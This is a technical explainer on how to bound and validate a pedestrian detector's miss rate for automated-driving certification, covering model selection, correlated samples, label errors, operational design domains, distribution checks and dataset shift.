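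All three bounds assume that the examples come from the same distribution P that defines the field error. A VC bound based on 10¹⁵ daytime images would guarantee a low error on more daytime images but would not limit the error at night. A fresh test set avoids the enormous sample size that led Delseny and colleagues to set the VC bound aside, but the developers still have to show that their test data resemble the data the system will encounter on the road.

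### Choosing among many models

Developers rarely test only one model. Suppose they train 1,000 candidates, all with a true miss rate of 3.0×10⁻⁶, and run each on the same million pedestrians. Each candidate has a 5% chance of finishing without a miss, so about 50 of them probably will. If the developers then pick one of those 50 and apply the rule of three, the bound they report will look sound even though they selected the model for a lucky result.

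The correction uses the union bound, which states that the chance of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their chances. If M models all have a miss rate of p, the chance that any of them passes without a miss is at most M(1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives

p ≈ ln(M/0.05)/n

For 1,000 models, the bound rises from 3.0/n to 9.9/n, so a bound of 10⁻⁶ requires 9.9 million pedestrians instead of 3.0 million. Even a million models would raise the bound only to 16.8/n. If the models are near copies of one another and miss the same people, the correction is larger than it needs to be.

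Splitting the data is usually better. The developers can choose a model on 500,000 pedestrians and test only that model on the other 500,000. If the model misses nobody in the second half, the bound is 6.0/n, where n is the full million. This is tighter than the union bound when there are more than 20 candidates.

Feedback makes the problem worse, because if the developers see a test result, change the model and test it again on the same data, the new model depends on the old result. The correction then has to cover every model they might have ended up with. Ten rounds with ten possible results each could lead to 10¹⁰ final models, which gives a bound of 26/n. If the developers look at the missed pedestrians themselves and retrain on them, the test set has become training data and only something like the VC bound still applies. A detector reports the boxes that score above some threshold,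 and developers who adjust that threshold after seeing the test results are also choosing among models.

The calculation gives the worst that reuse could do. Replications of popular benchmarks have measured how much it does in practice.

### A million frames of 20,000 people

So far each pedestrian has been a separate encounter. Suppose instead that the million samples are video frames of 20,000 people, with 50 frames of each. Survey statisticians correct for such groups with the design effect:

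design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = n / design effect

Here m is the number of frames per person, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how alike the results are within one person's frames. ρ is 0 if the results on two frames of one person are no more alike than those on frames of two different people, and 1 if the system always succeeds on all of a person's frames or fails on all of them.

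At ρ = 1 the design effect is 50 and the effective sample size is 20,000. With no misses, the upper bound is 3.0/20,000, or 1.5×10⁻⁴, instead of the 3.0×10⁻⁶ that a million separate encounters would give. Weaker correlation also raises the bound, to 1.8×10⁻⁵ at ρ = 0.1 and 7.6×10⁻⁵ at ρ = 0.5.

The developers cannot tell from a test without misses which of these values is right, because all the results are the same. They could estimate ρ from an earlier version of the detector that missed more people, but retraining may have changed which people are hard to detect and for how long. Without good evidence for a lower ρ, they should count people instead of frames, which they have to do anyway if the safety target is a rate per encounter. To do this, they apply the confirmation rule, such as 6 detections in 12 frames, to each person and record one result per person.

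If ρ is known, misses are rare and independent from one person to the next, and there are none in the test, the formula's bound may be too high but not too low. Failures are easiest to overlook in a sample when they are concentrated in a few people, and the design effect allows for the most concentrated pattern that a given ρ permits. Other patterns give smaller bounds. For example, if each person has their own miss rate and these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, the bound at ρ = 0.1 is 8.6×10⁻⁶, about half of what the formula gives.

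People are not always independent either. If the 20,000 were filmed on 400 drives, a dirty lens or low sun could affect everyone filmed on one drive. For such a fault, the test contains only 400 trials, and a test with no misses shows only that the fault affects fewer than 0.75% of drives. It is therefore sensible to count by the largest unit in which a single cause could produce all the misses, and this unit may differ between causes. Bayesian methods can instead treat the strength of dependence as another unknown.

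The 26,393 samples in Pai's Hoeffding example also have to be independent. At 12 images per approach, 2,200 approaches would supply enough images, but far too few independent ones.

Dependence also compounds with the other defects. If the developers used these same 20,000 people to select the detector from 1,000 candidates, the no-miss bound is 9.9/20,000, or 5.0×10⁻⁴. That is 165 times the bound they would get by treating the frames as independent and ignoring the selection.

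### Pedestrians missing from the labels

A test does not count a miss if the annotators overlooked the same pedestrian as the detector. The uncounted part of the miss rate is

uncounted misses = share of pedestrians without a label × share of those that the detector misses

Suppose that annotators omit one pedestrian in 10,000 and that the detector misses 5% of the people they omit. The uncounted miss rate is then 10⁻⁴ × 0.05 = 5×10⁻⁶, five times the rate in the example claim. The detector could miss 5% of these people while missing only one in a million of the others, because annotators tend to omit the people who are hardest to see. If it missed only one in a million of the omitted people too, the uncounted rate would be a negligible 10⁻¹⁰.

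A larger test does not reduce this error, because the error is not due to chance. Testing with 100 million pedestrians would shrink the sampling error but leave the 5×10⁻⁶ unchanged.

One omission in 10,000 is also a much lower rate than researchers have found in public driving datasets. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, rechecked the pedestrian labels in 1,497 images from KITTI, a widely used set of street scenes. Annotators drew boxes around the people in each image, and groups of 11 then judged whether each box contained a real human and whether that person was standing or walking. The original labels contained 896 pedestrians, and the recheck found between 42 and 683 that had been missed, depending on what counts. The low figure covers people who were at least 40 pixels tall, had at least an 80% probability of being a pedestrian according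 to the annotators' votes, and were outside the regions that KITTI marks as "don't care", where its annotators did not label objects individually. The high figure includes people of any size anywhere in the image, with a probability of at least 50%. Even the low figure is nearly 5% of the number originally labelled.

From a check of 200 images, Penquitt and colleagues estimated that even the most thorough labels in the study might omit about 0.5% of pedestrians. If a detector missed 5% of those unlabelled pedestrians, the uncounted miss rate would be 2.5×10⁻⁴. Each box took about 104 seconds of work to create and another 125 to validate, so labelling a million pedestrians this way would take more than 60,000 hours.

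A larger project from some of the same researchers covered all types of object in four datasets. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, spent 5,000 annotation hours on new labels for KITTI, another driving dataset called Cityscapes, and two sets of everyday photographs. Experts then searched 500 or 600 images from each dataset for anything the labels had left out. For the two driving datasets they found:

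| Dataset | Objects missing from original labels | Objects missing from new labels |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% |

KITTI looks especially bad because the experts counted every visible object, including those in "don't care" regions, and many were small. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall with a probability of at least 80%, the overlooked ones amount to 2.4% of the original labels in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes. The number of pedestrians rose from 4,487 to 7,381 in KITTI, but only from 3,419 to 3,559 in the Cityscapes validation images.

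New labels can also miss objects that the old ones included. Penquitt and colleagues (2026) found 711 boxes in the KITTI training images that were only in the original labels, and on review they accepted 501 of them as real objects. Combining two sets of labels is therefore safer than replacing one with the other.

These are research datasets, and a carmaker preparing for certification would presumably label more carefully. But the carmaker would have to prove an omission rate hundreds of times lower than the best rate in either project. An audit checks only a sample of the labels, so the sample's size limits what the audit can show. For *CROWD*, a collection of dashcam videos, a reviewer checked the start and end times of 225 clips and found no errors, yet *CROWD* (2026) reports a 95% interval that reaches 1.7%. To show that annotators omit fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000, auditors would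 have to check 30,000 pedestrians and find no omissions. They would also need a way to detect pedestrians the annotators could not see.

Software can show auditors where to look, usually by running a detector whose apparent false alarms they then review. Some of these turn out to be real objects without labels. In the 2025 pedestrian study, one of the two detectors found only 186 of 330 missing or badly placed labels. In the 2026 project, reviewing every apparent false alarm from a newer detector, however low its score, would have uncovered over 99% of the known label errors in KITTI and Cityscapes, but fewer than 2% of the boxes to be reviewed contained an error. Neither study's count of label errors includes objects that the new labels also lack. If the auditors use the detector under test, they cannot find the omissions that matter here, which are the people missed by both the original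 labels and that detector.

Video provides further evidence, because a person who is barely visible at 60 metres may be obvious at 15, and an annotator can then trace them back through earlier frames. This works only if somebody notices the person at some point. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) describes one driving scene in which annotators missed 24 objects throughout. A search of 46 scenes in a dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft found label errors in 32. Other sensors can also help. For example, a laser scanner may detect someone the camera misses in the dark.

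### What counts as a detected pedestrian

A detector marks each pedestrian with a box, and the developers have to decide how closely that box must match the labelled one to count as a detection. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Many benchmarks require a value of at least 0.5.

If two boxes are the same size, shifting one sideways by a third of its width reduces their overlap to 0.5. A threshold of 0.7 allows a shift of only about 18%. A detector whose boxes are typically off by a quarter of their width would therefore have high recall at a threshold of 0.5 and very low recall at 0.7, although the car would brake for the same people. Partly hidden people cause a similar problem. If a parked car covers someone's legs, the annotator may draw a box around the whole body while the detector draws one around only the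 visible 45%. The overlap is then 0.45, and the detection counts as a miss.

Badly placed labels have the same effect. In the 2025 KITTI recheck, 156 pedestrian boxes overlapped an original label by less than 0.5. This count excluded very small people and "don't care" regions. Some of these boxes may show unlabelled people who stood next to a labelled one. If all 156 were due to badly placed labels, a detector that drew every box perfectly would have a recall of only 83% against the 896 original labels.

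Labels in three dimensions can be wrong because objects move while the sensor scans them. A lidar, or laser scanner, typically takes 100 milliseconds to complete a full scan, during which a car on a motorway travels about 3 metres. Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues found boxes up to 2.5 metres out of place in ten sequences from each of three datasets (*Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, 2026). When they added random errors of a similar size to the labels of one dataset, a detector's average precision, a standard score that combines missed objects and false alarms, fell from 30.5 to 26.0. That drop probably overstates the effect on the whole dataset, because they had measured the errors in its ten fastest sequences. Pedestrians move more slowly, but their boxes are small. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 14 centimetres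 in a full scan, and a shift of that size reduces the overlap for a box half a metre deep to 0.56.

Exclusion rules can change recall even more. Suppose that 1% of pedestrians are small or mostly hidden and that the detector misses a tenth of them. Leaving them out of the test lowers the miss rate by 10⁻³, a thousand times the 10⁻⁶ in the example claim. Such rules are reasonable in benchmarks because annotators often cannot agree on what a 15-pixel smudge is. For certification, whether an exclusion is acceptable depends on whether the car could safely ignore the people left out.

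A minimum height in pixels is a poor way to decide which people a test should count. KITTI's cameras have a focal length of about 720 pixels, so an adult 1.7 metres tall appears 40 pixels high at 31 metres and 25 pixels high at 49 metres. A car at 50 km/h needs about 12 metres to brake, so either limit would include that adult well beyond the braking distance. At 100 km/h the car needs 48 metres, and a test that excludes everyone under 40 pixels would leave out adults between 31 and 48 metres away, whom the car must already have detected to stop in time. Even a 25-pixel limit would exclude a child 1.1 metres tall beyond 32 metres. Developers can avoid this by deriving the limit from braking distance and counting everyone within that distance, whatever their size in the image. Rules for excluding hidden people need the same care, because someone who steps out from between parked cars leaves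 the least time to brake.

A benchmark's categories can also leave people out of a recall figure. KITTI has separate classes for pedestrians, cyclists and people sitting down, so a recall figure for pedestrians covers only the first, although a car also has to stop for someone sitting on the road. The 2026 relabelling raised the number of people labelled as sitting from 222 to 1,030.

The same project shows how much labels and exclusion rules together can affect a score. Penquitt and colleagues (2026) scored six detectors against the old and new labels. On KITTI, a detector trained on the old labels had an average recall of 82.2% against them and 36.9% against the new ones, which include many small objects and the "don't care" regions. The recall of a more general detector, which finds objects from text descriptions, rose from 50.7% to 61.7%. On the other datasets, the detectors' ranking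 changed little, so old labels may be good enough for researchers who only want to compare models. But a certifier has to compare recall with a fixed target, and should settle the overlap threshold, the exclusions and the treatment of doubtful cases before the test begins.

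## Describing the conditions of use and sampling test data to match

The bounds above assume that the test pedestrians come from the conditions in which the car will drive. Even with perfect labels and fixed scoring rules, the developers therefore need a description of those conditions that is precise enough to sample from.

### Writing down the conditions

The usual starting point is the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. For a car, these might be road types, speed limits, weather and time of day. Aviation engineers tend to write an ODD as a table of parameters. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, a study from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), gives one for a neural network that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The other aircraft may be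 up to 2,800 feet above or below, the pilot's aircraft may climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute, and the closest approach may be up to 40 seconds away.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) separates the operating conditions of the whole system from those of its learned component, which need to be described in finer detail. A car's ODD may just list city streets at night, but its pedestrian detector also needs limits for street lighting, distance and how much of a person is hidden. Werner and colleagues want the component's table of conditions to give each parameter's distribution as well as its range. The collision-avoidance table has only ranges, and the DLR study had to supply the distributions separately.

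### Adding frequencies

To work with frequencies, engineers divide each parameter into a few bands. Every combination of bands, such as adults crossing at night in rain, is a condition class, and the operational profile gives the share of encounters that fall in each class. The field miss rate is then a weighted sum:

field miss rate = Σ (share of encounters in the class × miss rate in the class), summed over all classes

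An ODD without frequencies provides the list of classes but none of the shares. The cats and dogs in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a September 2026 report by Hans-Werner Wiesbrock of the Berlin company ITPower Solutions, show what is missing. The classifier gets 95% of cats and 85% of dogs right, and two testers with different mixes measure 94% and 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is

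(4/7) × 95% + (3/7) × 85% = 90.7%

Either tester could have calculated this figure by weighting the results for cats and dogs separately. If the specification is only "cats and dogs", the accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%.

For a pedestrian detector, the range can span orders of magnitude. Suppose it misses 10⁻⁷ of pedestrians by day and 10⁻⁵ at night. If 5% of encounters happen at night, the overall miss rate is 6×10⁻⁷, better than the example claim. If 30% do, it is 3×10⁻⁶, three times the claimed rate. An ODD that permits driving by day and by night allows either proportion of night encounters.

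The shares must also be shares of encounters, but published statistics often give shares of hours. If it rains 10% of the time and half as many people are out walking when it rains, about 5% of encounters happen in rain.

### Building a joint distribution

Frequencies for single factors are fairly easy to find. Weather services know how often it rains, and carmakers can count road types in recordings from customers' cars. Frequencies for combinations of factors are harder to find because there are so many combinations. Eight factors with five values each give 390,625, so even a million recorded encounters would leave most combinations with few examples or none.

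The frequencies of individual conditions, which statisticians call marginals, do not determine how often those conditions occur together. If 20% of encounters happen at night and 10% in rain, rainy nights could make up anything from 0 to 10% of encounters; if night and rain were independent, the figure would be 2%. If nearly all misses happen on rainy nights, the true miss rate could be five times the rate calculated by assuming independence. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the automotive standard ISO 21448 requires developers to account for this kind of dependence if they want to argue that a risk is low because a scenario is rare.

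Wiesbrock proposes a way to derive the probabilities of combinations of factors without specifying each one by hand. The modeller lists the factors in a diagram, attaches a marginal distribution to each, draws arrows between dependent factors, and labels each arrow with a short description of the dependency. An algorithm then looks for a joint distribution that reproduces all the marginals and follows the descriptions as closely as possible.

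Some descriptions are logical rules, such as "no snow in warm weather". Suppose it snows 5% of the time and is warm 60% of the time. If the two were independent, it would snow in warm weather 3% of the time. With the rule, all the snow must fall in the cold 40%, which leaves 35% for cold weather without snow and 60% for warm weather without snow. In this small case, the marginals and the rule determine how often each combination occurs.

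Other descriptions are curves. Temperature usually rises towards midday and falls again, so the modeller can draw a curve F that gives a typical temperature F(t) for each time of day t. Many joint distributions have the right marginals, and the algorithm chooses the one that minimizes the average distance from the curve:

average of |T − F(t)|, where T is the temperature at time t

This is an optimal transport problem, which mathematicians first studied as how to move earth from one set of places to another with the least work. The solution follows the curve as closely as the marginals allow. Real weather is less regular, so the modeller can add noise, which spreads the probability around the curve without changing the marginals. Finally, the algorithm turns the result into a Bayesian network, a chain of conditional probabilities from which testers can draw test cases at random.

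The method makes assumptions visible and easy to change, but the shape of each curve and the amount of noise rest on the modeller's judgement until somebody compares them with recordings, as Wiesbrock recommends. The worked example is a railway with weather, track, signals, stations, forests and cars on crossing roads. It uses equal probabilities where Wiesbrock had no better figures, and it omits dependencies between vehicles, such as cars slowing down near a crossing. Wiesbrock leaves modelling the movement of pedestrians to the reader, although it would be the most important part for a pedestrian detector.

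### When to stop dividing and when to stop testing

A modeller can always split a class further, for instance by dividing rainy nights into lit and unlit streets. Wiesbrock's rule is to stop when the system is likely to have the same failure rate throughout each class. This is the right criterion because the mix of cases within such a class does not affect the error rate. If the detector misses more people on unlit streets, a test with the correct share of rainy nights can still underestimate the error rate when most of those nights were filmed on lit streets.

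Wiesbrock admits that developers can hardly apply the rule systematically. In the example test, for instance, a single miss in a million is too little evidence to tell whether the miss rate is even within any class. In practice, Wiesbrock advises making the classes as fine as possible.

For ending the test itself, Wiesbrock gives a formula. Let p₀ be the highest acceptable failure rate and p the rate the developers expect, for example half of p₀. The number of randomly drawn test cases must then satisfy

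n ≥ (z₁₋α √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)²

Here α is the chance of rejecting a system whose failure rate is p, β is the chance of accepting one whose rate is p₀, and each z is the matching point on the normal curve, 1.645 for a chance of 5%. If p₀ = 10⁻⁶, p = 5×10⁻⁷ and both chances are 5%, the test needs 31.5 million cases. Wiesbrock expects simulators to provide many of these cases, but the developers would then have to show that the detector behaves the same way on simulated and real pedestrians.

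### Complete and representative

A test set is complete if it includes every combination of conditions, and representative if the combinations appear in the right proportions. It can have either property without the other.

It is easier to score highly on completeness. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, examined a public set of railway images for a network that marks the track. They counted pairs of labels, such as "fence" with "human", and found 712 of the 714 possible pairs, a coverage of 99.71%. But coverage measures only the listed labels, and the weather labels were only sunny, rainy and cloudy. When they added artificial fog to the test images, the average overlap between the network's output and the correct areas fell from 57.68% to 43.87%. A single image is also enough to cover a pair, so even full coverage does not establish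 that conditions appear in the test data in the same proportions as in use.

Testers often add rare cases on purpose, because a class that makes up one in 100,000 encounters contributes only about ten cases to a representative test of a million. Even if the detector finds all ten people, the upper bound on its miss rate in that class is 26%. Adding thousands of such cases gives a much more precise estimate for the class but distorts the overall average.

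In another experiment by Sahu and Carlan, a network for recognizing stop signs missed 3.33% of them in the original images and 32.6% once artificial snow was added. If snow occurs in 2% of encounters, the overall miss rate is 0.98 × 3.33% + 0.02 × 32.6% = 3.9%. A test set in which half the images have snow would give 18%. Adding snow reveals a weakness that the original images hid, but neither set's overall miss rate matches the rate in use. Developers can estimate that rate by scoring images with and without snow separately and weighting each result by its share of encounters, though this makes the estimate less statistically certain.

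A low overall miss rate can also hide a high one for some group. Wiesbrock imagines a detector that must miss no more than 10⁻⁸ of the people on a railway track. It misses 10⁻¹⁰ of people with light skin and 2×10⁻⁸ of those with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about 10⁻⁸ and the detector meets the requirement, although it misses people with dark skin 200 times as often. Wiesbrock therefore applies the limit to each group separately. By the rule of three, showing that the detector meets it takes a test on 300 million people from each group without a miss.

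### Testing whether the data match

Once there is a target distribution, the obvious way to compare the data with it is the chi-squared test. Engineers divide a parameter into bins and calculate

χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

The match between the test data and the conditions of use is rejected if χ² exceeds a limit that depends on the number of bins. For 100 bins and a 5% significance level, the limit is about 123.

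The August 2026 DLR study applied this test to 1.97 million rows of data from simulated aircraft encounters. One parameter, the time until closest approach, should follow a nearly uniform distribution because the simulator recorded it at regular intervals as it counted down. The test rejected that distribution with every number of bins tried, because χ² grows with the sample. If the data double and the proportions stay the same, χ² doubles too but the limit stays the same, so with enough rows any tiny deviation leads to rejection. The test also assumes that rows are independent, which successive rows from one flight are not. Small datasets can pass with a poor match, so a developer could improve the chance of passing by collecting less data.

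The researchers replaced the test with two measures of how large the deviation is. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is

D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)), summed over the bins

where P is the target share of each bin and Q the observed share. It is 0 for a perfect match and grows quickly when the target expects data in a bin that has almost none. Cramér's V removes the effect of sample size from chi-squared:

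V = √(χ²/n)

The researchers rate D below 0.05 and V below 0.1 as excellent, and D of 0.5 or more or V of 0.4 or more as a failure. They chose these limits themselves because EASA's guidance gives none. They also require at least one sample in every bin for either measure to count.

The time parameter passed easily, but the altitude difference between the two aircraft did not. The altitude data spanned 93% of the permitted range and filled 90% of the bins, but most of them lay within 500 feet of zero, whereas the target was spread over the full 2,800 feet on either side. D was 1.04, a clear failure, although the study reports V as 0.17, which it rates as good.

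The reported values of V do not fit the formula. For the time parameter, V = 0.0013 with 1.97 million rows would mean a χ² of 3.3, far too low for the test to reject the null hypothesis. The numbers would fit if the software had also divided χ² by 99, the number of bins minus one. Without that division, V for the time parameter would be about 0.013, still excellent, but V for altitude would be about 1.7. The altitude data would then fail on both measures, and much of the disagreement that the study attributes to the measures' different nature would disappear.

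A failure may also mean that the target is wrong. The researchers based their assumed targets on expert knowledge, and they acknowledge that dangerous encounters concentrate near small altitude differences. The method also checks one parameter at a time, so a pedestrian dataset with the right shares of night and rain would pass even if it contained no rainy nights.

Measures of this kind are too coarse for a claim of one miss in a million. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves a person lying on the road, and a test of a million encounters contains one such person instead of the expected 100. If everything else matches, D is about 0.0004 and V about 0.01, both excellent, and no bin is empty. But if the detector misses 10% of people lying down, these misses add 10⁻⁵ to the field miss rate, ten times the claimed rate, and the test would probably record none of them.

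### Taking the conditions from recordings

Experts may find it hard to write an ODD for a complicated environment, especially where the limits of one parameter depend on others. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, a DLR paper from January 2026, derive it from recordings instead. Their algorithm places a smooth bump over every recorded state and combines the bumps into an affinity between 0 and 1:

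affinity(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

where αᵢ(x) is the height of the i-th bump at state x. Two bumps with a height of 0.5, for example, give 0.75. A state belongs to the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold, which the algorithm sets so that no more than a chosen share of valid states, such as 10%, should fall outside. If engineers know of states that do not belong, the algorithm narrows the nearby bumps until those states drop out.

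Christensen and colleagues tried the method on the same kind of collision-avoidance system, for which the correct ODD was known. The algorithm built a region from 622,110 recorded states of the vertical part. Over 99% of the validation states it accepted were inside the correct ODD, but it accepted only 59% of the validation states that were inside. For the horizontal part, it accepted 46%. Both figures were low because the recorded flights missed much of the permitted space. The usual alternative, the smallest convex shape around the data, is worse at leaving out gaps. When the researchers removed one region from the vertical data, the convex shape still included 55% of the points there, compared with 4% for the new method.

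The resulting boundary does not show how often each condition occurs. The algorithm merges repeated states before it places the bumps, so a state recorded once affects the boundary as much as one recorded 10,000 times. It does keep the counts, which developers could use to estimate an operational profile. Christensen and colleagues also warn that the ODD will exclude valid conditions that were never recorded and include unsafe ones that were. For a car, excluding valid conditions is harmless only if the car can detect that it has left the recorded conditions and stop in time.

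### Conditions nobody has seen

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) point out in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* that it is always possible to find a new type of scenario, so no list of driving conditions is ever complete. ISO 21448 classifies scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that developers must judge whether the chance of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario is small enough, but the standard does not specify how many such scenarios there are or how often they occur.

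Random sampling limits how common an unseen condition is likely to be. By the rule of three, developers need about 3/f independent encounters for a 95% chance of seeing a condition that occurs in a fraction f of them, or about three million encounters for a one-in-a-million condition. The limit applies to each condition separately, so thousands of rare conditions may each fall well below it and together make up a noticeable share of driving.

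Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate that total while working at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s. The Good-Turing estimate uses only the combinations that appear exactly once:

share of future encounters in unseen combinations ≈ combinations seen exactly once / n

Suppose a log of a million encounters includes 40 combinations that appear once each. If we compare a randomly chosen encounter with the rest of the log, the chance that its combination doesn't appear there is 40 in a million. The next encounter is in nearly the same position, so the chance that its combination is new is about 4×10⁻⁵.

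A combination with probability p is absent from n encounters with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected unseen share is Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ. It appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so the expected number of combinations that appear exactly once, divided by n, is Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. For a large sample the two sums are almost the same, so the number of combinations seen once, divided by n, can be used to estimate the unseen share.

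An unseen share of 4×10⁻⁵ is 40 times the miss rate in the example claim. The detector may not miss all of these people, but to keep their contribution to the miss rate below 10⁻⁶, it must miss fewer than one in 40 of them, and the test contains no examples of them to show that it does.

The estimate of 4×10⁻⁵ is itself uncertain. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives its worst-case mean squared error as about 0.61/n. For a million encounters, that means a typical error of 8×10⁻⁴, 20 times the estimate, but the worst case requires far more than 40 rare combinations. A common approximation for the standard error is √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of combinations seen once and twice. With 40 combinations seen once, and if 20 were seen twice, the standard error would be 9×10⁻⁶, so the estimate would be roughly right.

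The encounters must also be a random sample of those in use. If testers film a second example of every rare combination, the number of combinations seen only once drops to zero and so does the estimate, although conditions on the road have not changed. Developers should therefore calculate the estimate from an ordinary driving log before they add any examples they sought out.

The answer depends on how finely the developers divide the conditions. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea to combinations seen fewer than a chosen number of times. With a threshold of five, they report that such combinations held about 95% of the probability, both in motion data from wearable sensors and in 275 hospital admissions grouped by diagnosis. They regard the agreement as a sign that the method is general, but it may be due more to the choice of categories. In one set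 of 1,533 sensor recordings, describing the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement as well as the activity raised the number of observed states from 14 to 78, and the 95% figure comes from a still finer division. With enough detail, every encounter is unique and the Good-Turing estimate for unseen combinations reaches 100%. Pal and colleagues note that merging categories gives only a lower bound on the probability of rarely seen combinations under the real, finer conditions. The useful level of detail is the one at which the miss rate stops varying within a class, which raises the same difficulty as Wiesbrock's stopping rule.

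### Categories that matter to the model

People divide driving conditions by what they find different or difficult, but a neural network's failures may not match those categories. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid argue that relying too heavily on human categories creates false confidence. They show a detector labelling street art on a building as a bus. They also cite the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. They propose examining the trained model to find which conditions the model itself distinguishes, though they are unsure how feasible this is.

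This objection is serious for any test set that developers assemble class by class. If a pattern on clothing causes the detector to make errors and nobody listed clothing patterns, a dataset with perfect proportions of rain, darkness and age can still have the wrong proportion of that pattern. The objection is much less serious for encounters drawn at random from actual driving. A random sample contains every factor in roughly the right proportion, including those nobody has identified, and the binomial bound doesn't require categories. However, the sample has to be very large and come from the places and seasons in which the car will drive.

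Failures can also reveal missing categories. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) treats an unexpectedly high number of perception failures in one kind of scene as evidence of an unmodelled condition. This should work well early in development, when there are many failures to compare, but a detector that misses one person in a million produces almost no failures to analyse.

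The categories can also come from the network itself. Sahu and Carlan looked for combinations of internal activity that the stop-sign test images never produced, and altered images until those combinations appeared. The network missed 98.33% of the stop signs in the altered images. Nobody knows how often a camera on a real road would produce such images, so there is no basis for weighting this figure in the field miss rate.

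## How far error has moved between test data and use

Researchers have used street scenes, aerial photographs, hospital records and public benchmarks to measure how much a model's error changes when its inputs come from a new source.

### Kinds of shift

There are two ways to split the distribution P of inputs X and correct answers Y:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

Here P(Y | X) is the probability of an answer given the input, and P(X | Y) is the probability of an input given the answer.

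In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, if the test images show summer afternoons and the car drives on winter evenings, the images will be darker and people will wear thicker coats, but the correct label for them is still "person".

In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. For example, pedestrians may make up a much smaller share of the objects a car encounters on a country road than in a city, but look the same in both places. The miss rate then stays the same, because it is calculated only over pedestrians, but the number of misses per hour and the share of alarms that are false both change.

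In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, so the same input has a different right answer. For example, one carmaker's rules may count a person on an electric scooter as a pedestrian and another's as a rider, so more data with the first carmaker's labels would not help a model meant for the second.

Real shifts usually combine several kinds. A new camera or a tinted windscreen changes every image even though the street is the same. Mathematically this is mostly covariate shift, but it will not show up in a table of road and weather conditions. The car can also cause a shift. If it switches its headlights to low beam, its images get darker. If people learn that automated cars stop for them, more may step into the road, and testers cannot record that before the cars are in use.

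### From one driving dataset to another

Bhowmick, Özeren and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception*, trained a detector from scratch on 6,000 images from KITTI, the German street scenes discussed earlier. Its average precision for pedestrians was 88.0% on KITTI's test images and 11.1% on BDD100K, a more varied American dataset that includes night, rain and snow. A detector trained on 6,000 BDD100K images lost little when tested on KITTI, scoring 67.3% on BDD100K and 64.1% on KITTI. But a second run with 8,000 BDD100K images scored only 49.0% on KITTI, so a single transfer result is not very reliable.

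An older study, *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2020), reports the log-average miss rate instead of average precision. This is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine settings that allow between 0.01 and 1 false alarm per image. The main results cover only people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. The two datasets are Caltech, filmed in Los Angeles, and CityPersons, filmed in 27 cities in and near Germany.

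| Detector | Caltech to Caltech | Caltech to CityPersons | CityPersons to CityPersons | CityPersons to Caltech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGCNet | 4.1% | 41.4% | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| CSP | 5.0% | 43.7% | 11.0% | 12.1% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 6.2% | 36.5% | 11.2% | 8.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 9.7% | 40.8% | 16.4% | 11.8% |

(The first dataset in each heading is the one used for training.)

When BGCNet is trained on Caltech, its miss rate is ten times as high on CityPersons as on Caltech. CityPersons is harder, since BGCNet's miss rate there is 8.8% even after training on it. The difficulty of the images therefore accounts for roughly a factor of two, and their unfamiliarity for nearly a factor of five. A shift can also lower the error. Cascade R-CNN, trained on CityPersons, does better on Caltech's Los Angeles images than on CityPersons.

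The datasets' contents explain part of this asymmetry. Caltech has 42,782 images but only 1,273 different people, whereas CityPersons has 19,238 people in 2,975 images. Hasan and colleagues also blame detector designs that researchers tuned to a particular benchmark.

A detector trained on one dataset can miss many more pedestrians in another, even when the two are similar. EuroCity Persons resembles CityPersons in camera position, resolution and region. Cascade R-CNN missed 17.4% of the pedestrians in EuroCity Persons after training on CityPersons, compared with 6.9% after training on EuroCity Persons itself. For pedestrians between 50 and 75 pixels tall, the figures were 40.5% and 12.6%.

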